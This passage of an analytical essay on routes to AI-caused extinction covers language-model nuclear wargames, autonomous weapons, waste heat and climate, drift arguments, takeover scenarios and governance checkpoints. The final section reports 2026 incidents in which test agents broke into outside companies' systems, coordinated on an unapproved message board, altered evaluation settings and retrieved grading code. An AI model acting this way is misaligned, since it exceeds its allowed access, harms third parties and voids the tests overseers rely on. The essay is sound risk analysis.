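Several researchers have studied what AI might do with this authority by having language models play leaders in invented crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

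In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In about three-quarters, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, though full-scale nuclear war was rare. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a known final turn.

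The sample was only 21 games, so the true rate for this set-up could be as low as about 76%. The set-up probably affected the result more than chance did. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models they tested tended to escalate but rarely used nuclear weapons. Payne instead started his players in a confrontation between nuclear powers and gave them many ways to use nuclear weapons.

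Models also differ in how much escalation they recommend. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested several models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios written by experts, and found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers could presumably train models to be more restrained, and newer models have already replaced most of those in these experiments.

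These experiments don't measure how likely an AI with real authority would be to start a nuclear war. The models may have responded as if the crisis were a game to win, and human players also use nuclear weapons in war games. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected them strongly. The experiments do show that a polite, helpful chatbot does not necessarily share the reluctance that has kept human leaders from using nuclear weapons in war since 1945. That is a good reason not to give a chatbot launch authority, and a reason to be cautious about its advice.

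### Why armed forces delegate, and why they hold back

Jamming puts the most immediate pressure on armies to hand control of drones to AI, because a drone that needs its pilot is useless once the link breaks. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail an optical fibre many kilometres long, which keeps the pilot in control because jammers cannot affect it. But the fibre limits range and can snag, so armies still have an incentive to use AI control.

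The need for speed is harder to avoid. A ship facing dozens of incoming missiles has seconds to respond, so navies have had guns with an automatic mode since around 1980. If attackers send hundreds of drones at once, defenders on land will want an automatic mode too. Commanders may prefer that every side keep people in the decision to fire, but they also fear that an enemy who doesn't will always shoot first.

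Governments have their own reasons to limit AI's control over weapons. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. An enemy who learns what a drone's software looks for can build decoys, and the same software error can occur in every copy. Officers also need weapons to stop when they order a ceasefire. Generals have less control over a battle if they cannot predict or recall their weapons, and the prospect of losing that control may restrain armies more reliably than any declaration.

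These objections are much stronger for nuclear weapons. Suppose a real surprise attack came once in 1,000 years, and a warning system produced a convincing false alarm once in 100 years. Ten of every eleven alarms would be false, so a machine that launched on every alarm would very likely start a war by mistake. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was an error, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

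Countries with missile submarines also gain little from automation, because the submarines could retaliate after a first strike even if their government took hours to decide. Drone commanders usually have less time to decide.

### How far is delegation likely to go?

Conventional weapons that choose their own targets will almost certainly become common. Simple versions have existed for decades, the parts are cheap, a major war is giving armies a strong reason to improve them, and a treaty banning them is unlikely before 2029. They will probably spread first in air defence and in attacks on vehicles and radars, where mistakes kill fewer civilians. An army might switch from guided to autonomous attacks without announcing it, because the same drone can do both and the army can change its software overnight.

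A government is much less likely to give an AI sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Leaders have guarded that authority closely, and most would gain little by sharing it. The more likely danger is that a leader with ten minutes to decide will approve whatever an AI recommends, much as some officers reportedly approved Lavender's targets. That approval would technically satisfy every declaration about human control. Even if this led to nuclear war, today's arsenals would probably leave survivors. Biological weapons might reach more people, but an international convention bans them, so a government would have to violate it to have any that an AI could control.

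A small nuclear power that expected its leaders to die in a first strike would have the strongest motive to automate retaliation, and would probably keep the details secret. Autonomous conventional weapons could make that motive more common. Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers showed that cheap drones can reach part of a nuclear force. If swarms could also find mobile missile launchers or track submarines, governments that now feel safe waiting for a human decision might begin to doubt that waiting is safe.

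## Could AI make the Earth uninhabitable?

A planet too hot to live on would kill even people who could hide from drones. In the view of Richards and colleagues, people decide how AI affects the climate. That is true of the electricity AI uses today, but it would be less true of an industry that machines ran and expanded by themselves, or of an AI that set out to change the atmosphere.

### AI's electricity and emissions

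Data centres, including the many that run email, banks and online shops rather than AI, used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025. The International Energy Agency puts their use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), and the world's total at 28,600 TWh in *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*.

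Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, and use by those built for AI grew by 50%. Over the previous five years, total data centre use had grown by 12% a year, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The IEA expects the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. In its high scenario from 2025, the share reached about 4.4% by 2035, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. Shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips make much faster growth before 2030 unlikely, but the IEA thinks demand could exceed its central projection after that, once suppliers catch up.

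Richards and colleagues were right that AI would become much more efficient. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and that replacing all the world's conventional web searches with simple AI queries would use less than 4 TWh a year. But people now also use AI to make videos, reason at length and carry out long tasks as an agent, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI data centres used 50% more electricity, those data centres did 15 times as much work. So far, efficiency gains have reduced the energy needed for each task but not AI's total energy use.

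The resulting emissions are still small. The IEA projects that data centres' emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes a year by 2035. That would be around 2% of the electricity sector's total and a little under 1% of the carbon dioxide the world now releases from fossil fuels. Climate scientists estimate that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. A century of emissions at the 2035 rate would add 35 billion tonnes and warm the planet by less than 0.02°C.

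How people use AI also affects emissions. The IEA estimates that by 2035, well-documented uses such as running factories more efficiently could save about 3% of the energy that the world's consumers and businesses use. That is roughly 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what it expects data centres to use in 2030, but these savings depend on companies overcoming obstacles such as a lack of digital skills. Faster economic growth from AI could also raise energy demand by 1 to 4%. Since these effects are about the same size, it is unclear whether AI will raise or lower emissions overall. The IEA expects energy policy and technology to affect demand much more than AI-driven growth will.

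### Could climate change kill everyone?

Even if AI caused a much larger share of emissions, those emissions would probably not cause extinction. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C. That much warming could kill a very large number of people through heat, drought, floods and hunger, but it would leave much of the world habitable.

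*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) collects estimates of how much warming would be dangerous. One modelling study found that rapid warming of about 6°C might be enough to collapse global biodiversity. At 10 to 12°C, heat and humidity could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals, because a body that cannot cool itself by sweating overheats even in the shade.

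People would still have places to go. Michael Vermeer of RAND wrote in Scientific American that they would look for new places to live, at the poles if necessary. About 50 million years ago, the world was probably more than 10°C warmer than it was before industry, and forests grew in the Arctic while early primates lived further south. That warmth developed over a much longer time than people would have, and there were no humans who needed to grow crops in it. But it suggests that 10°C of warming would leave somewhere for a minimum viable population to live.

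The philosopher Toby Ord concluded in *The Precipice* (2020) that the direct risk of extinction from climate change was very low. He roughly estimated a one in 1,000 chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe over the next century, which includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers as well as extinction. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers had studied the worst cases far too little. They worried about famine and war as well as heat, and about a damaged civilisation being less able to survive the next disaster.

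Some of the unknowns could make warming much worse. A 2019 modeling study by Tapio Schneider and colleagues found that at about three times today's level of carbon dioxide, a type of low cloud that reflects sunlight could break up, adding another 8°C of warming. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* describes early evidence that one abrupt change in the climate can set off others, and that large and complex ecosystems may collapse faster and more completely than small ones. These findings are good reasons to cut emissions and study extreme warming, but none of them shows how everyone would die, including people in places like Greenland and Patagonia.

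AI could contribute much to this danger only if governments let it expand for decades on fossil fuels. Some of that expansion is happening already, and the IEA estimates that gas generators at data centres, mostly in the United States, might supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. But people could switch to other power sources at any point, and AI's emissions would have to grow enormously to threaten human survival.

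### The heat from a machine economy

Energy use would warm the planet even if nobody emitted any carbon dioxide. Nearly all the energy people use, including clean energy, ends up as what physicists call waste heat, whether it first drives a car, lights a room or runs a chip.

People use energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts. Spread over the Earth's whole surface, that is 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, almost 70 times as much, so waste heat makes little difference to the global climate today.

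A simple calculation shows how much growth would change this. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, so each degree takes roughly 1.2 watts per square metre. Ten degrees would then take

10 × 1.2 = 12 watts per square metre

12 / 0.04 = 300 times today's energy use

A 300-fold increase in energy use is just over eight doublings. At 2.3% annual growth, which multiplies energy use tenfold each century, it would take about 250 years. If energy use doubled every year, the pace Binder calculated for a fully automated economy, it would take about eight years, or about 12 with the slower start that Binder expects.

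Balbi and Lingam, who study how long any technological civilisation could live on a planet like the Earth, use a more careful formula:

ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^¼ − 1

ΔT is the warming and T₀ is the present average temperature, about 288 kelvin (15°C). Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the share of sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3. The formula has a fourth root because a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

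By this formula, ten degrees of warming takes about 35 watts per square metre, or 870 times today's energy use. This is higher than the figure of 300 times because the formula leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps heat. Balbi and Lingam therefore say the real warming would probably be greater than they calculate. In the table, the lower figure in each range allows for feedbacks at 1.2 watts per square metre per degree, and the higher figure comes from their formula.

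| Warming | Possible effect | Energy use compared with today | Time at 2.3% growth a year | Time if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Collapse of biodiversity | 180–510 times | 230–270 years | 7–9 years |
| 10°C | Large regions too hot for people | 300–870 times | 250–300 years | 8–10 years |
| 42°C | The planet starts losing its water to space | 1,300–4,300 times | 310–370 years | 10–12 years |

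The methods differ by a factor of about three, but because growth is exponential, this changes the date by only about 50 years at the slow rate and less than two years at the fast one. Reducing waste heat tenfold would delay the date by a century at the slow rate and a little over three years at the fast one. Balbi and Lingam find that even with growth of 1% a year, a planet like the Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

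Extinction would probably occur between the last two rows, since people could survive near the poles after ten degrees of warming but not on a planet with an average temperature of 57°C. The oceans would delay the warming because they take years to decades to heat up. The delay would help only if people used it to stop the growth, since the heat already released would keep warming the water.

### Why the source of the energy matters

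A nuclear reactor adds heat to the Earth by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, and a fusion plant would do the same. A solar panel adds heat only by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected, because the rest would have warmed the ground anyway.

Suppose 1,000 watts of sunlight fall on a patch of desert that reflects 30% and absorbs the other 700 watts. A solar panel that reflects only 5% would absorb 950 watts. It would turn perhaps 200 of these into electricity, which becomes heat when used, and the other 750 into heat immediately. The panel would therefore produce 250 watts more heat than the bare desert. A nuclear plant generating the same 200 watts of electricity would add about 600 watts of heat, because it converts only about a third of its heat into electricity. The panel would add less than 250 watts on darker ground. In the ideal case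 that Balbi and Lingam consider, where panels are perfectly black and efficient, the added heat is only 30% of the power produced.

Solar power on the ground would also run out of room before it overheated the planet. Three hundred times today's energy use is 6,000 terawatts. If solar panels supply an average of 100 kilowatts per hectare, producing that much would require more than the Earth's entire surface, including the oceans. Long before the heat became deadly, the panels would shade so much cropland that people would starve. Dangerous waste heat would therefore have to come mainly from nuclear fission, fusion, or power collected in space and beamed to Earth.

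### Would anyone let it grow that far?

A machine economy could reach these temperatures only if people first automated industry almost completely, gave it an energy source far larger than sunlight on available land, and then let it keep expanding on Earth. The warming would be easy to measure, but if energy use doubled every year, the eventual warming from waste heat would rise from one degree to ten in a little over three years. At 2.3% annual growth, the same rise would take a century. Governments often take longer than three years to negotiate a treaty, so a limit agreed before the growth began would be much safer than one adopted in response to the heat.

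The machines' human owners would have a strong reason to accept such a limit, since they would live on the same planet. The owners could keep expanding in space, where sunlight is more plentiful and waste heat does not warm the Earth. An AI would have a weaker reason to stop, because chips can run at temperatures that would kill a person, and ten degrees of warming would mostly make them harder to cool.

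While people control industry, extinction from waste heat looks very unlikely. After an AI takeover, it would be one of the more plausible ways for everyone to die, because it requires only an AI that pursues rapid growth and does not care about people. An AI that cared even slightly about people might limit the heat, because it could expand in space instead.

### Would a well-meaning AI drift the same way?

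The philosopher Forrest Landry thinks people would die even if the AI in charge started out wanting them to live. Landry calls this argument substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material a machine or an animal is made of. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 181*), Landry compared AI to the first living cells, which had no wish to reproduce, though only those that did have descendants today. The host suggested that if there were 10,000 early AIs in 2050 and only a few tended to expand, those few would dominate by 2100, and Landry agreed.

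*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the argument in nine steps without endorsing it. An AI that maintains itself has to keep repairing, replacing and redesigning its parts. Nothing can foresee all the effects of these changes, so some parts will eventually behave in ways that help them spread, whatever the AI's original goals. Natural selection favours those parts. The AI cannot suppress them all, because that would require more control than any system can have. Over time, the machinery changes its surroundings in ways that suit machines, and living things die as a side effect.

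In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Remmelt argues that an environment that suits machines might be deadly to humans. Human bodies depend on chemical reactions that need a narrow range of temperatures, while computer hardware is mostly inert at those temperatures, tolerates a much wider range and takes extreme heat to make. Remmelt reports Landry's estimate that the shift to such an environment would wipe out whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. Machine parts could reproduce in days or months and reuse existing software, whereas evolution took billions of years to produce humans.

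Supporters and critics agree that the argument depends mostly on the claim about control. Suppose one machine part in a million has a change that makes it spread 10% faster each year than the others. The changed parts would become as common as the others in about 145 years. If the AI found and removed 10% of the changed parts every year, they would become rarer instead, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Landry therefore has to show that harmful changes would spread faster than any AI could remove them.

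One critic of Remmelt's essay suggests that many copies of an AI could check one another's software and switch off any copy that had changed. Remmelt answers that such checks can catch a corrupted file but not a subtle problem spread across mines and factories, so the changes that remained would be the ones the checks could not detect. Readers had a similar argument under *What if alignment is not enough*, another posting of the nine-step summary. One pointed out that engineers keep complicated systems running with very few failures by paying for backups. Another replied that a Boeing airliner lost a door panel in flight even after two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. That example partly supports the critics, because although the controls failed, regulators then grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected and repaired them, and the fault did not spread.

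When a reader asked for a link to the proof that enough control is impossible, a defender of the argument said people would first have to spend a lot of time understanding its premises. That may be so, but other people need a proof they can check before they accept that extinction is inevitable. Even if some effects can't be controlled, it doesn't follow that together they would make the Earth uninhabitable.

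The claim that machines and living things have incompatible needs is also weaker than it seems. Making chips takes great heat and toxic chemicals inside the factory, but chip factories already operate near cities. Machines might rust less without oxygen, but the air contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it. Even if the world made 1,000 times as much steel as it does now and each year's output rusted completely, using up the oxygen would take about 1,500 years. An AI could deliberately remove oxygen faster, but Landry's argument is about side effects.

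Critics also suggest that a well-meaning AI could avoid the problem by putting most of its industry on other planets, or by shutting itself down once it realised that it was becoming dangerous. Remmelt objects that this assumes the AI would stay well-meaning long enough to do so. Another defender adds that an AI with any goal besides protecting people might prefer to keep running. These replies are reasonable, but they show only that the AI might fail to protect people, whereas Landry claims that it must fail.

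The nine-step summary makes a better point, which is that people limit their damage to nature partly because they need nature to survive, and an AI that did not need it would lack that reason for restraint. Any society that handed its industry to such an AI would need another way to control pollution, and would have to keep that control working for centuries. Extinction by gradual drift would therefore require people to build self-sufficient AI, give it control of most of the Earth and lose the ability to correct it. This seems possible over a few hundred years, but there is no good evidence that it would be the normal result.

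### Changing the atmosphere on purpose

The clearest threat of extinction in RAND's study came from greenhouse gases that are much more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the Earth too hot for people to live anywhere. For comparison, the world makes more plastic than that every year.

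The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat" (quoted in The Sociable), but the researchers found it unclear what AI would contribute. A government or another group could in principle attempt the same thing, so this is partly a chemical danger that would exist without AI.

The gases would keep heating the planet after the attacker was gone, so even an AI that depended on people could cause extinction this way. The Sociable's summary of this scenario lists only three abilities: organising large-scale chemical production, hiding its purpose and effects, and aiming for extinction.

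Producing a few hundred million tonnes of such gases would be a serious obstacle. That is far more than the world now makes, so an attacker would need a large new industry, with raw materials, power, workers or robots, and somewhere to store or release the product. An international treaty already requires countries to report how much they make of some of these gases. Customs officers, tax inspectors, suppliers and neighbours could also question the factories' purpose.

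Scientists also measure the composition of the air at stations around the world. In 2018 they reported that emissions of a banned gas that damages the ozone layer had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes a year, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards. A release of a few hundred million tonnes would be more than 10,000 times as large. But the emissions had been rising for about five years before scientists reported them, so air measurements work best alongside factory inspections, where inspectors can find a problem before anyone releases the gas.

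If the gas escaped, people would have some time to respond, because the oceans would slow the warming. They could close the factories and move towards the poles. They might also cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this and lowered global temperatures by about half a degree for a year or two, but people would need far more cooling and would have to maintain it for centuries. A few thousand people might live through part of that period in cooled shelters, although they would need power, food and spare parts on a planet where nobody could work outside for long.

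Vermeer emphasises that this could not happen by accident. While people are still in control, it would require an AI or a human group that wanted everyone dead, vast chemical production capacity, and years of secrecy. Governments could make it even less likely by restricting the most potent gases, as Vermeer recommends, and by inspecting large chemical plants and requiring human approval for what automated factories make.

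Most of these protections would disappear after a takeover. Monitoring stations might still detect the gas, but nobody would have the power to close the factories. An AI that wanted everyone dead could then use this method to reach people its drones had missed.

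## Would people stop before the conditions were met?

Almost every route to extinction depends on people first building something dangerous or handing over control of it. Richards and colleagues expect a series of checkpoints along the way, where people could see the danger growing and turn back. A checkpoint protects people only if they notice they have reached it, agree on what the next step would mean and can refuse to take it. It also fails if an AI or another group of people can get round their refusal.

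One refusal could be enough to stop a route. If a route had ten checkpoints and people had an even chance of refusing at each one, the chance of getting through all ten would be 1 in 1,024. But this assumes that refusals are independent and permanent, which they probably wouldn't be. Competition that pushes a company past one checkpoint is likely to push it past the next. A company can also apply again after a refusal, and with a 10% chance of approval each time, it would have about a 52% chance of being approved within seven attempts.

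### Noticing in time

New buildings are easy to notice. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, counted 833 groups opposing data centres across 49 American states.

It is much harder for outsiders to see what happens inside an AI company. In July 2026, AI agents in a security test at OpenAI broke into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the models involved was unreleased, so nobody outside OpenAI could have tested it beforehand.

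Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is AI's ability to do things with serious consequences, and C_control is people's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt it. There is no agreed way to measure either, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a widening gap between them does not prove that control has become inadequate. People therefore must rely on partial signs, such as how long a factory can run unstaffed or how often an AI breaks out of a test.

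People also have to react quickly enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If production of humanoid robots kept doubling every six months, a law that took two years to pass would apply to an industry 16 times as large as the one it was written for.

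People could notice sooner if independent evaluators worked inside AI companies with roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators voluntarily. Evaluators would be a more reliable safeguard if the law required companies to admit them and protected their right to report what they found.

### Agreeing on what it means

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws called recent AI behaviour a "warning shot" and asked the leading companies to slow down together. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax" on 14 September. Klare thinks the Hugging Face break-in shows that a superintelligence would pursue its own interests. Many officials and technology executives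 instead compare AI to steam power and electricity, which caused some hardship but were hugely beneficial.

Governments could reduce such disagreements by deciding in advance what would count as a danger sign. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, is an attempt to do this. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company that offers such a system to others would be covered only if it had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order them to slow the system or shut it down.

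These thresholds are easy to check, but they are based on money rather than danger. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not have covered that incident because it began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

A useful threshold for resource competition might be a chip factory that could run for a month with nobody on site. Governments could agree now on what they would do if someone built one. Otherwise they would have to start debating this when the factory was already making money.

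### Why companies find it hard to refuse

Suppose two AI companies can each slow down or race. A company that races while its rival slows down wins most of the market. Racing also creates a risk of a disaster that would cost each company 50 units of profit. The risk is 10% if one company races, 12% if both do and zero if neither does.

| This company | Its rival | Profit | Profit minus expected loss from disaster |
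|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Slows down | 10 | 5 |
| Slows down | Races | 2 | −3 |
| Races | Races | 4 | −2 |

If the companies consider only profit, each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would earn more if they slowed down together. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If they also count the disaster, each does best by slowing down if its rival does and racing if its rival races. Companies that took the danger seriously might therefore stop if they could check that their competitors had stopped too, but the others would stop only if a law required it.

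In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their request fits the last column of the table, because such tools would be useful mainly to companies willing to stop if others did.

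The pressure to continue is partly financial. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that companies tied to expectations about AI make up about 40% of the American stock market, so even people who never use AI could lose savings if development stopped. American companies and officials also fear that China would take the lead if they slowed down alone. Still, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its model training. A company can evidently stop briefly after a shock, but staying stopped while competitors catch up is much harder.

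### How small steps add up

Companies might also give up control gradually, without facing a decision that looked dangerous. In Hendrycks's account, people check an AI's work carefully at first. After months or years without a mistake, they remove the checks to save money. Later they give the AI vaguer goals and let it spend the company's money, direct other AIs and decide who works there. Each step is profitable and looks safe because the previous one succeeded.

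A clean record can be misleading when disasters are rare. Suppose an AI makes one disastrous decision in every 10,000. It would have about a 90% chance of making its first 1,000 decisions without a disaster, so a company that removed its human checks after those 1,000 decisions would usually think it had good evidence that the AI was safe. If the AI then made 1,000 decisions a day, the first disaster would come after about ten days on average.

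Going back would also become harder. Experienced workers would retire, customers would get used to the faster service, and there might be nobody left who remembers how to do the job by hand. Still, Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegating work does not by itself mean losing influence permanently, because people may keep the right to decide and the ability to replace the AI. Airlines, for example, still train pilots to fly without the autopilot. A power company could keep crews who knew how to run the grid manually, but it would have to pay for skills it hardly ever used, and a competitor could save money by not keeping such crews.

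### When people have refused

Toby Walsh argued for the Australian Human Rights Institute that permits, courts and protesters can frustrate even a very intelligent planner, and opposition to American data centres has put this to a practical test. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stan, and 45 worth $68 billion in the second, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026) in *Coming to a county near you*. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that some governments now act before a developer has proposed a project. New York has a statewide pause on the largest new data centres. Merino (2026), in *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid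 rising backlash*, found measures to ban or restrict data centres on ballots in eight states that November.

This is good evidence that companies with money and technical skill can't always get past a county board, but weaker evidence that people would stop AI from becoming dangerous. Many of these projects were only delayed, and developers can build elsewhere. The opponents' complaints are also mostly about electricity bills, water, pollution and noise. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia wants a statewide pause that would exempt projects that did not raise bills, pollute or rely on secret deals. A company could meet those conditions however dangerous its AI was.

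Some countries have refused far more powerful technology. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Sweden abandoned its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s, and South Africa dismantled six bombs it had already built. Scientists have also held back. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause on certain genetic engineering experiments, and most researchers complied until safety rules were agreed at a conference the following year.

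People gave up less by refusing in these cases than they would with AI. A nuclear weapon earns its owner no money, and it requires uranium or plutonium that inspectors can try to track. The biologists gave up only some months of work. Automation is profitable at nearly every step, and data centres look much alike from outside. The treaty banning biological weapons seemed to succeed, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. These examples make long-term restraint in AI seem possible, but mainly if governments can check on one another and find a way to share the benefits that they would otherwise race for.

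### What had force by December 2026

The US government showed that it could stop a model quickly. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). A later version, issued in June, called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to powerful models. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in practice.

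Officials can block the release of a model, but whether they do depends heavily on what they want at the time. Companies and the public cannot easily predict what would make a model too dangerous to release. A company may also still be able to use a blocked model internally, where it could help to design factories or the next model. A law with published tests would be easier to rely on than an informal arrangement that a president could abandon.

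In September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord morally binding, but that it created no new legal requirements.

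In November, Amodei (2026) proposed something stronger in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give testers time to find problems, but unless someone had the power to extend it, it would slow development without stopping it. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders would have to trust the company to reach that conclusion against its own financial interests.

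Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could spread cheap precautions quickly. It would probably do less for a precaution that made a company lose its lead, since attracting more engineers might not make up for the lost customers.

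The Kill Switch Act was still in a congressional committee in late November. It would impose fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day ($7.3 billion a year) on a company that defied an emergency order. Senate negotiators were drafting a separate bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, so it could remove some state checkpoints while adding a federal one.

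Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a national pause on data centres, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley called for one after the November elections. The economist Matt Hasan, speaking to Newsweek, distinguished politicians who want companies to pay their own costs from those prepared to halt construction nationally. Counting every critic of data centres as a supporter of a pause would therefore exaggerate its chances.

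Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), his office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. It could help countries agree on what a danger sign means, but it was only a plan, and such plans can be slow to become binding, as they have been in talks on autonomous weapons.

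| Response | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US control of model releases | In use, through export controls and informal requests |
| State AI safety laws | Passed in some states |
| State and local pauses on data centres | Some in force |
| White House accord | A voluntary promise by six companies |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | A request from employees |
| Amodei's plan | A proposal for legislation |
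| Kill Switch Act and national data centre pause | Bills that Congress had not passed |
| Manchester Compact | A proposal for talks in 2027 |

### Agents that reached systems nobody had granted them

Refusing permission does not stop an AI that can act without it. METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on a message board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

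OpenAI also said that five agents had run commands on its research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). This is especially worrying for checkpoints because people use evaluations to decide whether a model is safe, and a good result may no longer be evidence of safety if the AI can change its own test.

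Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

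In all these cases, people had asked the agents to practise attacking computer systems, so the break-ins are weak evidence of how often an AI would attack anything unprompted. The agents seem to have been trying to do well in a test rather than to gain lasting power or hurt anyone. But that doesn't make the behaviour safe, because an AI that ignored a boundary to improve its score might also ignore one that kept it out of a power station's controls.

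The break-ins are strong evidence that digital boundaries can fail. They are only weak evidence that an AI could take any of the three routes to extinction today, because entering a network falls far short of controlling industry or weapons. An agent inside a company's network cannot make the staff maintain a machine, and it cannot build a robot to replace them. Nuclear forces also use physical locks, separate networks and several people to prevent an unauthorised launch.

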